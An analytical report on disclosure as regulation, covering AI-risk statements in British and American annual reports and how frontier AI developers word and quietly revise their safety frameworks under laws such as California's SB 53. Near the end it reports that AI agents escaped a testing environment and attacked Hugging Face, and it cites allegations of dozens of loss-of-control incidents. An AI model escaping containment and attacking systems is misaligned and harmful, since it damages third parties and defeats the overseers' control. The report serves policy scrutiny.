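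An experiment in San Francisco supports the point about timing. The city worked with the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages, where people were already deciding where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to intentions for higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

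The toxic release figures depend more on intermediaries. People who live near a factory rarely face a decision that would lead them to look up its emissions, except perhaps when buying a house. Nicholas Sanders, an economist, found that an expansion of the inventory changed households' beliefs about local pollution, although earlier studies had found no effect on their behavior. Journalists can bring the figures to more people. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) found that a factory's emissions received more press coverage when more newspapers were nearby. Companies have reason to care about that coverage if it affects their customers or their share price.

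Fung, Graham and Weil rated restaurant grading as one of two "highly effective" disclosure regimes, based on the Los Angeles evidence. The surviving results support much of their reasoning, since diners responded to the cards and restaurants got better scores. But a restaurant can also protect its revenue by persuading an inspector to deduct 2 points instead of 4. The more readers respond to a figure, the more the discloser gains by manipulating it. Outside inspection reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, as the spike in scores at 90 shows. The toxic release figures are less protected because the factories calculate their own.

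Regulators in both regimes also had to decide what to count. Los Angeles had to decide how many points to deduct for cockroaches. The EPA chose pounds, which are easy to add up, but a pound of a solvent counts the same as a pound of a carcinogen. Anyone who scores AI companies on their transparency has to make similar choices. For some risks, an obvious measure would reward the wrong behaviour. If companies had to publish the number of forced-labour cases they had found among their suppliers, companies that had never looked for any might report the fewest.

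## AI risk in the annual reports of listed companies

After 2011, American companies filled their annual reports with generic warnings about cyberattacks. Researchers can check whether companies describe AI risk any better in the same reports. Most companies that mention AI risk began only after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so the record is short, but three large studies already cover it. AI developers also publish separate documents about the safety of their systems.

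### Sorting the British reports

British law requires annual reports to describe a company's principal risks, and the Financial Reporting Council asks, in non-binding guidance, for descriptions specific to the company. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) examined how companies write about AI under these rules, using 9,821 reports that 1,362 British listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026.

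A keyword filter first picked out passages containing terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". Vaguer terms such as "data analytics" did not count on their own. The filter kept two paragraphs on either side of each match and produced 24,189 passages. Some matches were accidental, because water companies write "ML" for megalitres.

A language model then classified the passages in two stages. The first stage identified whether the company was using AI, attributing a risk to it, naming a supplier, reporting harm that AI had already caused, or mentioning it only in general terms. It also discarded the accidental matches. The second stage sorted the risk passages into ten categories, such as cybersecurity and regulation, and rated how much substance they contained:

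| Rating | What the passage contains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Nothing particular to the company | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" |
| Moderate | An area of risk, but not both a mechanism and a concrete response | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" |
| Substantive | A specific mechanism and a concrete response | The company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with EU law by a stated date |

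Each report received the most common rating among its risk passages, so a report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones counts as moderate.

### More mentions, little more detail

| Year of publication | Reports mentioning AI risk | Reports with a substantive rating | Substantive share of reports mentioning AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 14% |
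| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% | 11% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% | 10% |

Companies wrote about AI risk far more often, but the share of those reports that were substantive has stayed near 10% since 2023. The share was higher in 2021 and 2022, but it was based on very few reports. The number of substantive reports rose from about three in 2020 to 67 in 2025.

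Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, 78.5% were rated moderate and 11% boilerplate. The typical company named an area of risk without explaining how the harm might happen or what it was doing to prevent it.

The scale is generous, though, because thousands of companies could print its moderate example about regulation unchanged, which would make it boilerplate in the usual sense. The model also did not rate general mentions of AI, which appeared in 56.1% of the 2025 reports, so the ratings leave out some of the emptiest text. But most companies that included general mentions also made more specific statements, and only 6.9% of reports contained only general mentions.

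To check the model, a human annotator labelled 474 passages from 15 large companies. The model found 97% of the passages that belonged in the risk category, and 82% of the passages it put in that category belonged there. It was much less reliable at sorting risks into the ten categories, where its labels overlapped with the annotator's by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jaworski and Sutton think this is partly because the model assigned valid labels that the annotator had missed.

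Jaworski and Sutton had only one annotator, so they could not measure how often two people would agree. They also reviewed every disagreement between the annotator and the model before settling the correct labels, which may have biased those labels towards the model's answers. The published agreement figures do not cover the substance ratings, which they describe as approximate. The gap between 41.2% and 4.3% is wide enough that it would remain even with considerable error, but small changes in the substantive share from year to year probably mean little.

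### American filings

American companies began mentioning AI risk at almost the same pace as British ones. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual 10-K filings for AI keywords. The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for the 2020 reporting year to 43% for 2024. The British figure for reports published in 2025, many of which cover 2024, was 41.2%.

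About 26% of the American companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the section describing their business. Some may have added a fashionable risk to be safe, as companies did with cyber risk. But a company can face AI-assisted fraud or a rival's AI product without using much AI itself.

The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. The most common subjects were legal and competitive risks, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act or falling behind rivals. The largest technology companies tended to attribute wider harms to other people's misuse of AI and rarely acknowledged their own part in developing it. Meta, for example, warned that it might be unable to see or control how third parties used the technology.

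Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe boilerplate as common in all the groups they read. They did not measure it systematically, so their judgement doesn't contradict the British finding that only about a tenth of reports that mentioned risk were pure boilerplate. They also found more concrete passages. For example, Cognizant, an IT services company, explained that testing AI applications for security, accuracy and bias was costly and could reduce its profit margins.

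### Which risks the largest companies acknowledge

A company can be specific about a minor risk and ignore a serious one. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the AI risks that companies acknowledge with those that experts consider most severe. The researchers, most of them at MIT, studied the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They used 539 documents, including annual reports, sustainability reports and AI policies.

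A language model searched for acknowledgements of 24 risks, and a human reviewer checked the result for each risk at each company. The researchers took the severity ratings from their earlier survey of 272 experts, who judged how much harm each risk might cause between 2025 and 2030.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a margin of about eight points either way. The risks that companies did acknowledge were often not the ones that worried experts most:

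| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies | Among the experts' five most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | No |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | No |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | No |
| False information | 16% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception | 4% | Yes |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 0% | Yes |
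| Concentration of power | 0% | Yes |

Across all risks with usable ratings, severity and acknowledgement had no clear relationship (rank correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

Part of this gap reflects the purpose of the documents. An annual report covers dangers to the company, whereas the concentration of power is mainly a danger to everyone else, so a food manufacturer would have little reason to discuss it at length. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it. But even in sectors rated extremely vulnerable, companies left 77% of the relevant risks unacknowledged.

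Omissions are harder to excuse at companies that develop general-purpose AI. Of the 13 such companies among the largest 100, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. The researchers left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed when they drew the sample, and documents about individual models, where developers might discuss misalignment in more detail.

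The British researchers relied on one annotator, and the study also suggests that another might have labelled a fair number of their passages differently. When pairs of people judged whether the same passages acknowledged an AI risk, their agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the model and people was somewhat higher, at 0.64 to 0.88.

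### Four explanations for the missing detail

Jaworski and Sutton offer four explanations for the lack of substance, and more than one may be true. Annual reports may encourage hedged language about any new risk. Companies may not yet manage AI risk well enough to have details to report. They may mention AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. Or they may have the details but withhold them for fear of lawsuits or a bad reaction from investors.

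The nature of annual reports can't fully explain why so few of their AI risk disclosures are substantive. In 2025, 33.8% of the British reports that described a company's use of AI did so substantively, compared with 10.4% of those that mentioned AI risk. The comparison is imperfect because a company could earn the top rating for use by naming a system and what it did, while a risk passage had to describe both a mechanism and a response. Other kinds of document have a similar weakness. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risk, but rarely connected it to a particular risk. A better test would apply one scale to the same company's annual report, sustainability report and AI policy.

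If inexperience is the main cause of vagueness, companies should become more specific with practice. The substantive share has been flat since 2023, which counts slightly against this, but vague text from newcomers could obscure improvement among companies that started earlier. Jaworski and Sutton have published their classified passages, so someone could check by following the companies that first mentioned AI risk in 2023. American sustainability reports became only slightly more concrete as companies gained experience, which gives little reason for optimism.

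The difference between two British markets fits the compliance explanation. On the London Stock Exchange's Main Market, 57.8% of the 2025 reports mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies. AIM companies must also describe their principal risks, but they do not have to follow the listing rules or the UK Corporate Governance Code. Their size could also explain the gap, since smaller companies probably have fewer staff to write about such risks. Comparing companies of similar size on the two markets, or the same companies before and after they switched markets, would help separate the effect of the rules from that of size.

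A change to the code may provide another test. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, boards that follow it must declare whether their material internal controls were effective. If these boards start to describe specific AI controls while AIM companies do not, the requirement will have produced detail that companies did not volunteer. If the boards publish only a standard declaration, the compliance explanation would be stronger.

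Evidence from American lawsuits already supports legal caution as an explanation for vague warnings, since companies with vaguer warnings were less likely to lose rulings on them. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, also blames lawsuits for the length of risk sections. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) quotes his complaint in February 2026 that companies "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation". *One Idea To Fix The SEC's Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Hakki, Nallengara and Ebersole, 2026) reports that Atkins noted the section was originally meant to be two or three pages long.

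Atkins has suggested two remedies. One is a shared list of common risks, published outside annual reports, that companies could refer to instead of repeating those risks. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) explains that this could leave more room for company-specific risks, provided investors can easily consult the list. The other is a safe harbour for companies that don't discuss how they might be affected by widely publicised events that are likely to affect most companies.

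These changes would show whether fear of lawsuits makes companies add generic AI warnings. They would be a weaker test of why companies withhold specific facts, because neither change would protect a company that published an awkward fact. To learn why companies withhold them, researchers would need to compare public reports with internal risk records. If a company published a vague report but kept detailed records, that would suggest it was withholding information deliberately, while empty records would suggest inexperience.

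### Exaggerated claims and the SEC

Companies can also make exaggerated or misleading claims about AI, which the SEC calls "AI-washing". Gary Gensler repeatedly warned against the practice when he was SEC chair. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the SEC's enforcement actions have already led to fines, and they cite its 2025 charges against Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, over misleading statements about an AI product.

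Atkins has acknowledged that the SEC brought such cases, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Chair Touts Open-Minded Approach to AI*. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's head of enforcement has also said its lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

Enforcement against exaggeration, like the signed declaration in the British slavery bill, discourages false claims more than vague ones. A company takes more legal risk by claiming that a named system detects 95% of fraud than by writing that AI "may impact our business". Unless companies are also required to give specific facts, this enforcement could make cautious companies vaguer.

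On 4 December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to two, with two abstentions, to recommend that companies disclose more about AI, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The main proposals, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), are that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose any board oversight of it, and report how they use it and, where material, how it affects their operations and customers.

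Atkins replied that the existing rules already require companies to disclose material effects, and warned against writing new requirements for every "new thing". Hester Peirce, another commissioner, asked why disclosure should be uniform when companies use AI in different ways. This objection seems weak, because companies can give different answers to the same question. She also worried that companies might set up unnecessary oversight bodies just to have something to disclose. This concern is more serious, because a rule that rewards the appearance of oversight could produce little actual oversight.

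Experience with the SEC's cybersecurity rule suggests that the committee's proposals would have mixed results. Nearly all large companies named the officer responsible for cybersecurity when the rule required it, but many hedged about material effects. The D&O Diary also criticises the committee for not explicitly covering the risks of AI, or the effects on a company of AI that other companies use. It gives the example of Reddit, whose shareholders alleged that it had played down the effect of Google's AI on its business.

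Saeri and colleagues propose requirements aimed more directly at risk. Every large company would report on a short common list of risks, then on others that matter in its sector or follow from its role as a developer or user of AI. A bank, for example, would cover AI-enabled cyberattacks because of its size and AI-assisted fraud because of its sector. Companies would also have to state which safeguards address each risk.

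Listing risks alone might produce little more than a page of acknowledgements, since Australian companies often gave thin answers on the subjects they were required to cover in reporting on slavery. Connecting safeguards to risks is more promising, because a company that reports AI-assisted fraud as a risk would have to name a safeguard against it or leave a visible gap.

### Text drafted by language models

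Companies can now use language models to draft their disclosures. Jaworski and Sutton cite a 2025 article by Chiu, which warns that this changes who writes the text and how far readers can rely on it. None of the three studies measured how much of the text came from a language model.

Language models could make generic text even easier to produce. If a company asks one for a paragraph on AI risk without supplying any facts about itself, it will probably get text that would fit any competitor. But a model could also help a company that keeps good records, for example by turning a list of AI systems, tests and incidents into readable prose. In both cases the model would make the writing easier, but it would not reduce the legal or competitive risks of revealing the facts.

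Boilerplate would also become harder to measure. A language model can reword a competitor's paragraph so that few phrases match, which would lower a boilerplate score based on shared phrases even though readers learn nothing new. Rating the substance of a passage avoids this problem, but a passage would score well if a model had invented a plausible budget or deadline for it.

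## The safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not in the study of the world's largest listed companies, describe their models' most severe risks in a different kind of document, the frontier safety framework. This is a published policy on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

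Most of the earlier disclosures described what a company had done or what might happen to it, whereas a safety framework consists mainly of promises about what the developer will do if a model becomes dangerous. Outsiders can hold a developer to a precise promise, but almost any decision is consistent with a vague one. A developer can also rewrite a promise before having to keep it, so readers need to know how the text has changed as well as its current wording.

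### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have an if-then structure with four parts:

- A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would make it much more dangerous.
- Tests, which developers call evaluations, show whether a model has reached the threshold.
- Safeguards either protect the trained model from theft or stop users from getting dangerous help from it.
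- A consequence sets out what the developer will do if the safeguards are not ready.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It also promises safeguards during development for any model that reaches the more serious "Critical" threshold.

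One vague part can make the rest of a framework uninformative. For example, a precise threshold and a good test are of little use if the developer commits only to having managers consider a pause when the threshold is crossed. Ideally, an outsider who saw the test results could use the framework to predict what the developer would do next.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, to publish frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025. *Evaluating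 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that had made the commitment but not kept it, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made the practice a legal duty when it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report certain safety incidents (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

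In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), SB 53 and the Code also regulate revisions. The details of the New York law below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those of the Illinois audit from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

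| Rules | What they fix | What they leave to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | A public framework covering set subjects; a justification within 30 days of a material change | Where the thresholds lie and which safeguards they trigger |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The substance of the commitments |
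| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Duties similar to California's; yearly independent audits from 2028 | The substance of the commitments |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers, including one that the model has not reached; a yearly review; a changelog with each update, which must reach the AI Office within five business days | Where the tiers lie |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring specificity because it requires tiers to be measurable, which makes a vague tier hard to justify. SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer approaches thresholds. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a company that breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. None of the four sets of rules specifies how much risk is acceptable.

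### Similar structure, different wording

METR's catalogue of nine common elements shows that the twelve frameworks have much the same structure. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover protection against theft, and nine set capability thresholds. The more demanding elements are less common. Eight companies set conditions for halting development, and seven aim to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. Of the 108 possible pairings of company and element, 89 are present, and six companies have all nine elements.

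This convergence has some obvious sources. Developers read each other's policies, and METR has written example drafts, which it presents on its *Published company policies* page as illustrations rather than recommendations. Laws also affect the text. Zhu found that a passage on revisions in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document, follows SB 53 almost word for word.

Sharing a structure does not make the frameworks boilerplate, and their thresholds differ. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerns a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. Microsoft's "High" level refers to "meaningful uplift" for a person with similar training. Google DeepMind instead asks whether a model would add to expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

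These companies use different wording, but a reader can't tell whether "significant" help is more than "meaningful" uplift, or whether either would amount to severe harm. The frameworks are therefore somewhat uniform, like a standardised format, but don't allow the comparisons that make such a format useful.

### How much the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a framework 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with lower scores for discretionary wording. They then weighted the criteria by importance.

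Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54%. For example, if one company scored 80% on testing and 0% on audits, and another scored 10% and 50%, their equally weighted averages would be 40% and 30%, but a framework combining the best of both would score 65%.

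This pattern suggests vagueness more than copying. The combined framework would score no higher than the individual ones if all twelve companies had published the same text, but they were specific about different things. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies that Stelling and colleagues considered the leading developers. For example, G42, an Abu Dhabi company, commits to yearly external audits, and NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. A company with less capable models may find such promises easier to make because it is less likely to face a costly decision under them.

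The frameworks were strongest on procedure. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But all twelve scored below 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept, and all scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings. Similarly, British slavery statements contained more about how companies assessed risks than about what they found.

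Much of the vagueness comes from a few small words:

- Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated". In version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- xAI, the developer of the Grok models, first committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. In its August 2025 version, it wrote "we may notify".
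- Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the threshold if a competitor's model could do the same.
- OpenAI leaves all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the risks that remain after safeguards.

xAI's draft also contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final text in August 2025. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The timing doesn't show why xAI removed them, but a numerical threshold would have made the result awkward.

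The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose demanding criteria, based on practices that other dangerous industries had developed over decades. Some equivalent methods for AI may not exist yet. They also judged only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed or whether the company kept it, so a company could score well with a precise threshold set far too high. There is also a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Readers can verify the discretionary wording more easily than the exact scores, because they can check whether a framework uses "will" or "may".

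### How Zhu traced 710 commitments

A score describes one version of a framework, but developers keep revising their frameworks. In a September 2026 study, Zhu examined how much a reader could learn about these revisions from the developers' own accounts of them. Zhu collected every retrievable version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. These include commitments that first appeared in the later version of a pair.

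Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what consequence would follow. Rewording at the same strength did not count. Zhu then read the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and placed each material change in one of three groups:

| Group | What the company changed | What its account told readers |
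|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release after mitigation | The measure had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partially announced | Microsoft moved from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve | It was "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | OpenAI turned a promise of continued access for external researchers and governments into a discretionary clause on outside testing | Nothing |

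The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict version counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not. Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 partially announced:

strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392 = 64%

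lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

Companies clearly announced only 140 of the changes, or 36%. The other four pairs were all xAI's, and they have no rate because xAI published no account of any of them.

The rates also depend on the unit of counting. A changelog that mentions one change in a section and omits four others tells readers nothing about those four, but it does show them where to look. When Zhu counted whole sections, treating a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

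Some revisions did not get a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with an altered file that was also labeled version 1.1. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones.

### Most existing commitments became weaker

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, including xAI's, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. Zhu counted changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another as weakenings, but the share was still 70% without these mixed cases.

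The changes are more mixed than the 75% figure implies, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Meta alone added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision. A new commitment may matter less than the one it accompanies, and the counts don't measure this.

One of the clearest losses of specificity was in Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, the threshold referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though Google DeepMind's announcement described the revised definitions as "sharpened". If a model made research 2.3 times as fast as in 2020–2024, an outsider could make a strong case under the old wording that it had crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, the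 company could argue about both how large the increase must be and which years to compare it with.

xAI made a similar change in June 2026. Its previous framework accepted a model for release only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. The revised one refers to acceptance criteria with a "margin of security". A 50% limit on dishonesty was hardly strict, but an outsider could at least check it.

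Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions. By the lenient measure, the rates were almost the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the affected subject about equally often in both cases, but they were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that it had become stronger.

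Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs omit changes. The people who write a changelog may describe a revision by theme and lose track of individual commitments. That would explain why so much goes unmentioned, but not why the direction of a change affects whether it is mentioned. Decoupling, the gap between displayed policies and daily work, explains that effect better. But the pattern does not prove concealment, because the writers may simply be keener to describe the new measures they worked on.

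### Whether SB 53 made revisions clearer

SB 53's duty to justify material changes took effect in January 2026, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. By the strict measure, 92 of 153 material changes (60%) were silent in the three accounted revisions completed before then, compared with 160 of 239 (67%) in the five completed afterwards. Across all twelve pairs, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell slightly, from 78% to 72%.

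The law therefore did not bring an obvious improvement, but eight revisions are far too few to measure its effect. The companies also differ between the two periods, and the later group includes Naver, a South Korean company. The comparison omits four small revisions that Anthropic published in 2026 with every edit marked. Including them would have made the later period look better, because Zhu treated marked-up revisions as fully disclosed.

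The coding has limits too. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the first round and the repeat checks, although Anthropic's framework was among those studied. Zhu reviewed many of the results individually, including every disputed one. Two other versions of Claude then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on how openly companies had announced the changes was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

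Most of that disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Re-examining disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict figure is steadier. No comparable figure exists for other kinds of corporate policy, so it is hard to know whether 64% is unusually high.

### Justifications, changelogs and marked-up text

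California requires a justification of a material change, while the EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can comply with either and still leave readers unsure what it has stopped promising. Suppose that a developer replaces "We will test every model before release" with "We will test every major model before release". It could describe the revision in several ways:

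| Form | What the developer publishes | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | "We are focusing our tests where the risk is greatest" | The reason, but not the change |
| General changelog | "Updated the scope of testing" | The subject, but not the direction |
| Marked-up text | The old sentence with "major" inserted | The exact edit, but not whether it matters |
| List of material changes | "We no longer promise to test minor models before release" | The change and its direction |

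Longer explanations of revisions were not reliably more complete. In its account of its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words but clearly identified only 28 of 86 material changes. It did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower silent revision rates, though with eight revisions this is only suggestive.

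Zhu tested marked-up text on a smaller Anthropic revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The markup showed all five material changes. By the strict measure, Anthropic had not announced two of them in its changelog or version history. But readers of the markup had to find the five among fifteen edits, many of them trivial, and Anthropic never explained whether two of the changes strengthened or weakened the commitment.

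Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. This seems a modest burden for a company that has just rewritten the policy. The developer would still decide which changes were material, so combining the list with marked-up text would probably be most useful. Readers also need the old version. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

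### The case for flexibility

Developers have good reasons not to fix every detail in advance. The risks concern capabilities that may not exist yet, and a threshold that seemed sensible in 2023 may measure the wrong thing. A company that can't revise a bad commitment will either follow a bad policy or break its word. Stelling and colleagues accept that some loose wording may be pragmatic and that a revised public text doesn't necessarily mean weaker practice inside the company.

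Competition is another reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful developer if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Several companies have therefore made their commitments depend partly on what others do. One company's lower standard can then justify another's. An outsider also has to judge the whole industry to decide whether one company has kept its promise.

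Anthropic used both arguments to justify its February 2026 revision. Its earlier policy committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities got ahead of the required security. Version 3.0 replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development as needed if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable, and it separated these from its recommendations for the whole industry. It believes some risks require all developers to act together.

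This was more candid than weakening the wording without saying so, and Stelling and colleagues cite it as an example of a revision with public reasons. If Anthropic no longer intended to pause alone, readers were better off knowing. Anthropic had been less open in October 2024, when it weakened its original commitment to pause, promising in some cases to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" instead. Zhu found no mention of this change in the account of that revision.

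The case for flexibility supports changing a commitment, and sometimes weakening it, but not leaving the change out of the changelog. Listing every change would do little to limit developers, except that they could no longer weaken a commitment without attracting attention.

### First disputes under SB 53

An early dispute over SB 53 was about how to read a vague sentence in OpenAI's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without the extra safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that its wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report that accompanied the model.

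A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises can encourage them to promise less. In the simple model of disclosure costs, suppose that a specific commitment not only costs c but also exposes a company to an expected fine q, because someone could prove that the company had broken it. The company at the threshold t is then indifferent when:

t − c − q = t ÷ 2, so t = 2(c + q)

With a cost of 0.1, an expected fine of 0.05 raises the share of companies that write generic text from 20% to 30%. The penalty in Britain's slavery bill could instead lower that share if officials apply it to empty statements. California could avoid the problem by also penalising frameworks that are too vague to break, but officials would first have to decide how specific a framework must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists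 the level of detail among the choices the state has to make.

A serious incident in July 2026 exposed another gap. Hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

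California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

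No court has yet ruled on these allegations. But no analysis of OpenAI's framework could have revealed a gap between 80 incidents and 27. Investigators could find one only by getting information the company had not published.

Pressure for stricter rules has grown since the attack. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to go further, a year after lobbying against it. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors.

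On 18 November, California published recommendations that would take away much of the discretion SB 53 gives developers. According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and release. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. These are proposals, and the hardest drafting is still to be done. To set a baseline that outsiders can check, the state would have to choose measurable limits of the kind that Google DeepMind and xAI have removed from their frameworks.

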